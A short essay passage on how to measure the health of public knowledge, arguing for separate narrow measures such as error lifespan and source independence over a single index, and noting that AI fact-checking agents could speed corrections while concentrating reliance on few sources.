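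People also disagree about what a healthy society looks like. Some want almost no limits on speech, while others want platforms to remove harmful claims. A single index that gave credit for removing false claims quickly would favour the second group's view before anyone had collected any data.

Measuring narrower things separately would be more useful. Researchers could record how long errors survive in a widely used encyclopaedia, how many independent sources support widely believed claims, and how often people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. AI might improve some of these and worsen others. For example, agents that constantly check articles could remove errors within minutes but leave everyone relying on the same few sources, and therefore sharing any errors that remain.
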